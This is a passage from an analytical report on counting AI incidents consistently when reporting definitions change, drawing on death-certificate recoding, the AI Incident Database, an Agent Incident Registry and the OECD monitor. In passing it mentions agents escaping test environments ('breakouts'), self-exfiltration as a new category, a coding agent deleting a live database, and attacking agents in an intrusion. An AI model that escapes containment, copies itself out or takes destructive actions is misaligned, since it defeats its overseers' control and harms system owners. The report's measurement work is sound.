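The ratio gives only the net effect of a revision. The new text might keep all 60 old incidents and add 30, or drop 20 of them and add 50. Both revisions give a ratio of 1.5, but the second makes a much larger change to what the series measures. Anderson and colleagues found a ratio of 1.0068 for cancer, even though the new rules moved a substantial number of deaths into that category and others out of it. An agency should therefore also publish how many events count under both texts, under only the old one, and under only the new one.

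Small numbers make the ratio imprecise. The death study had 33 syphilis deaths under the ninth revision and 21 under the tenth, a ratio of 0.64 with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.87. AI agencies' totals will often be closer to the syphilis totals than to the pneumonia totals. If the new text keeps all 60 old incidents and adds 30, the interval around the ratio of 1.5 runs from about 1.3 to 1.8. The estimated rise from 2026 to 2027 on the old basis could then be from 27% to 70%.

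### When the mix of events changes

A comparability ratio stays accurate only while the mix of events remains similar. Alzheimer's disease had a ratio of 1.55 in the 1996 data, mainly because the tenth revision counts as Alzheimer's nearly all deaths that coders had previously put under "presenile dementia". By 1998, deaths under the old dementia code had risen from 11,877 to 15,672, while those under the old Alzheimer's code had risen only from 21,397 to 22,725. Although neither set of rules had changed, Anderson and colleagues calculated that the ratio was probably at least 1.69 for 1998 and could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999.

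The mix of AI incidents could shift much faster. Suppose that in the invented example the old text covers only events that cause harm, and the new one adds breakouts that harm nobody:

| | 2026 | 2027 if the mix stays the same | 2027 if breakouts grow faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful events, counted under both texts | 60 | 90 | 65 |
| Harmless breakouts, counted only under the new text | 30 | 45 | 70 |
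| Total under the new text | 90 | 135 | 135 |
| Actual ratio | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

In the last column, harmful events have risen by 8%, but an agency that applied the 2026 ratio to the total would estimate a 50% rise. Agents getting better at escaping test environments could easily cause such a shift within a year.

An agency can guard against this by calculating separate ratios for different kinds of event and by dual-coding a fresh random sample every year. It should also be careful about applying an overall ratio to one company or one type of model. CDC gives a similar warning about applying overall ratios to groups defined by age, race or sex, because groups that die of different causes may have different ratios.

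In the death study, every death had a certificate, whichever revision coders applied, so recoding moved deaths between categories without changing the total. AI agencies lack such complete records, because nobody files a report on an event that falls outside the reporting law. During the overlap, developers therefore have to report events that meet either the old definition or the new one. If they report only what the old definition requires, the agency will miss most of the events that the new one adds, and the ratio will be too low.

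A law that replaces the old definition all at once leaves no period when incidents are counted under both definitions. The agency could ask companies to report voluntarily under the new definition beforehand, but those that volunteer may not be typical.

### New categories and the growth of "other"

A category with no counterpart in the old scheme has no ratio, because there is no old count to divide by. When the United States adopted the tenth revision, its main list for publishing causes of death grew from 72 categories to 113. Pancreatic cancer and alcoholic liver disease, for example, had no category of their own on the old list. Anderson and colleagues solved this by assigning the detailed ninth-revision codes to the 113 new categories.

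An AI agency that starts counting self-exfiltration in 2027 could similarly search its stored facts for earlier cases. If the records aren't detailed enough, the series has to begin in 2027, and tables should show earlier years as "not collected" rather than zero. The agency can publish the new category separately and keep a continuous series for the unchanged clauses.

Categories based on a particular technology gradually stop fitting new events. Sidhu and colleagues ask how a scheme can stay meaningful without being revised so often that its counts can't be compared. The Agent Incident Registry came out only in 2026, but 113 of its 487 records (23%) already have "other" as the category for how the event began. Kumar and colleagues keep the original description beside each category in the registry, so they can sort the "other" records again when they add new categories.

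A scheme would last longer if its main categories were based on what happened, such as an agent entering a system without permission or a person losing money. People will still be able to recognise an unauthorised entry after current model designs have disappeared. The technical details could go in a separate, dated field.

The AI Incident Database applies several classification schemes to the same incidents, so each scheme can change without affecting the others. But classifying incidents takes work, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the database's two most prominent schemes covered only 214 and 188 of more than 750 incidents. A trend calculated from either scheme would leave out most of the database.

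### What counts as one incident

Changing the counting unit can alter a total more than changing the criteria does. The Hugging Face intrusion in July involved one test, five affected online services and about 700 attacking agents, so it could count as 1, 5 or about 700 incidents. If an agency switches from counting attacks to counting victims, it needs to dual-code that change too, by counting the same incidents both ways.

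In 2022, the AI Incident Database's backlog included research showing that small changes to a street sign could fool an image classifier. This research did not meet the criteria for an incident because nobody had yet exploited the flaw. McGregor and colleagues created a separate tier for such "issues", which readers could search alone or together with incidents. The database could then record more risks without inflating its incident count. McGregor and colleagues also expected the tier to encourage companies to disclose first and settle the classification later, because reporting an issue does not presume that an incident occurred.

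The counting problem came from systems that repeat the same failure. If a facial recognition system at a checkpoint keeps misidentifying people, editors can't investigate every error as a new incident. McGregor and colleagues proposed recording repeats as "variants" of the first incident, each labeled with that incident's number followed by a variant number. Analysts could then count the repeats or leave them out.

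The database still uses both terms, but its definition of a variant has changed slightly. In 2022 a variant had to share "the same causative factors" as a known incident. Under the current guide by Atherton and McGregor, the factors must be "substantially similar", and a similar topic is not enough. Some events that would have counted as separate incidents in 2022 may therefore be variants now. The guide also describes a variant as a "distinct incident", so anyone who publishes a total should state whether it includes variants.

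Old entries can change as well. Editors aren't required to fill in new fields for every old record, and the counts for a company or system may change when they tidy up its entries. Researchers comparing years should therefore use a saved copy of the database and give its date.

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly when the algorithm entered the process, and that the harm continued as children went into foster care and families faced severe debts. Editors could count the whole scandal as one incident or count each family's case separately. Neither choice is clearly wrong, but switching between them would make earlier and later counts impossible to compare.

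The database normally dates an incident by when the event happened. If that date is unknown, editors use the date of the first harm, then the date of a filing or first report, and finally the publication date. Government agencies need a similar rule, because a developer may not discover a December intrusion until February. If agencies count by the date of the event, totals for recent periods will keep rising as developers find older cases.

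### Why the Agent Incident Registry's shares do not measure risk

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and news reports. They found 602 candidate incidents disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026, then merged 115 duplicates. Each record has a permanent number. An attack campaign counts as one record, however many victims it has.

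The registry separates realised harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability. The coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 caused realised harm. The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw counts only as demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer.

Overall, 184 of the 487 records (38%) involve realised harm, but the share depends almost entirely on how the events became public:

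| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack observed in use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that someone reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

If researchers had published twice as many vulnerabilities and demonstrations, with the same low rate of harm, the overall share would have fallen from 38% to about 24%, even though agents would have been no safer. The yearly shares change for the same reason, and the 2026 data are incomplete, so Kumar and colleagues warn against reading the yearly shares as a trend in risk.

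A single prolific publisher can have a large effect on the share of records that involve realised harm. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, that share was 24%. It rises to 31% without the largest source, a website that contributed 75 of the records, and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

In the same 336 records, the share with realised harm is 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous agents. This difference could come largely from what people choose to study and disclose, rather than from autonomy making agents more dangerous. Vulnerability reports and research demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 assistant records but only 26 of the 59 records for fully autonomous agents.

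Kumar and colleagues disclose that they work for a company that sells agent-security products. This conflict of interest could have influenced what they collected and how they coded it, although their main warning makes the registry less useful for advertising the danger of agents.

### The OECD monitor and media attention

The OECD monitor is much larger, but it depends on what journalists cover. In early December 2026 the OECD's *AIM* page listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards. Software groups news articles into events, and language models then classify each event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.

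Some of the hazards it records are warnings rather than events. In early December, these included speeches or appeals about AI risk by the head of MI6, Bill Gates and an investor in Anthropic. Public debate about AI safety can therefore raise the count even if no system has malfunctioned.

The monitor also had two entries on 4 December for what appears to be the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. The OECD adds articles to an event for only four days and acknowledges that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. A story that develops over months, as the Hugging Face intrusion did, could produce several entries.

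The models do not always follow the OECD's definition. In one case, bank staff and police in Taiwan stopped an 81-year-old man from losing money to a scammer who used AI-generated images. The monitor labelled this an incident, with the explanation that the harm had been "narrowly averted", although the OECD normally treats a near miss as a hazard. If a future model classified such cases differently, the incident count would change even if the written definition stayed the same. The OECD could measure the effect by running both models on the same articles, which is another form of dual coding.

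To adjust for growing media interest, the OECD also reports incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news events. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD conference presentation, found that reported incidents were rising while this share stayed stable. According to the monitor's current page, the share has fallen. Neither result shows whether AI is becoming safer. If incidents rise by 50% while AI news doubles, the share falls by a quarter, even though more people may have been harmed.

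OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups the reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some take up a declining share, and others come and go. Shares like these have a similar weakness, since a theme's share can fall just because journalists have started writing more about something else.

The AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledges the same influence on its own records. In its roundup for February to April 2026, it noted that deepfake scams were prominent in its intake because they were prominent in reporting. It also reported a "pronounced cluster" of incidents involving AI agents, months before the July intrusion.

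To tell whether agents are becoming riskier, an agency would need a rate such as incidents per million runs. Developers could include the number of runs in their quarterly reports and note any change in what counts as a run.
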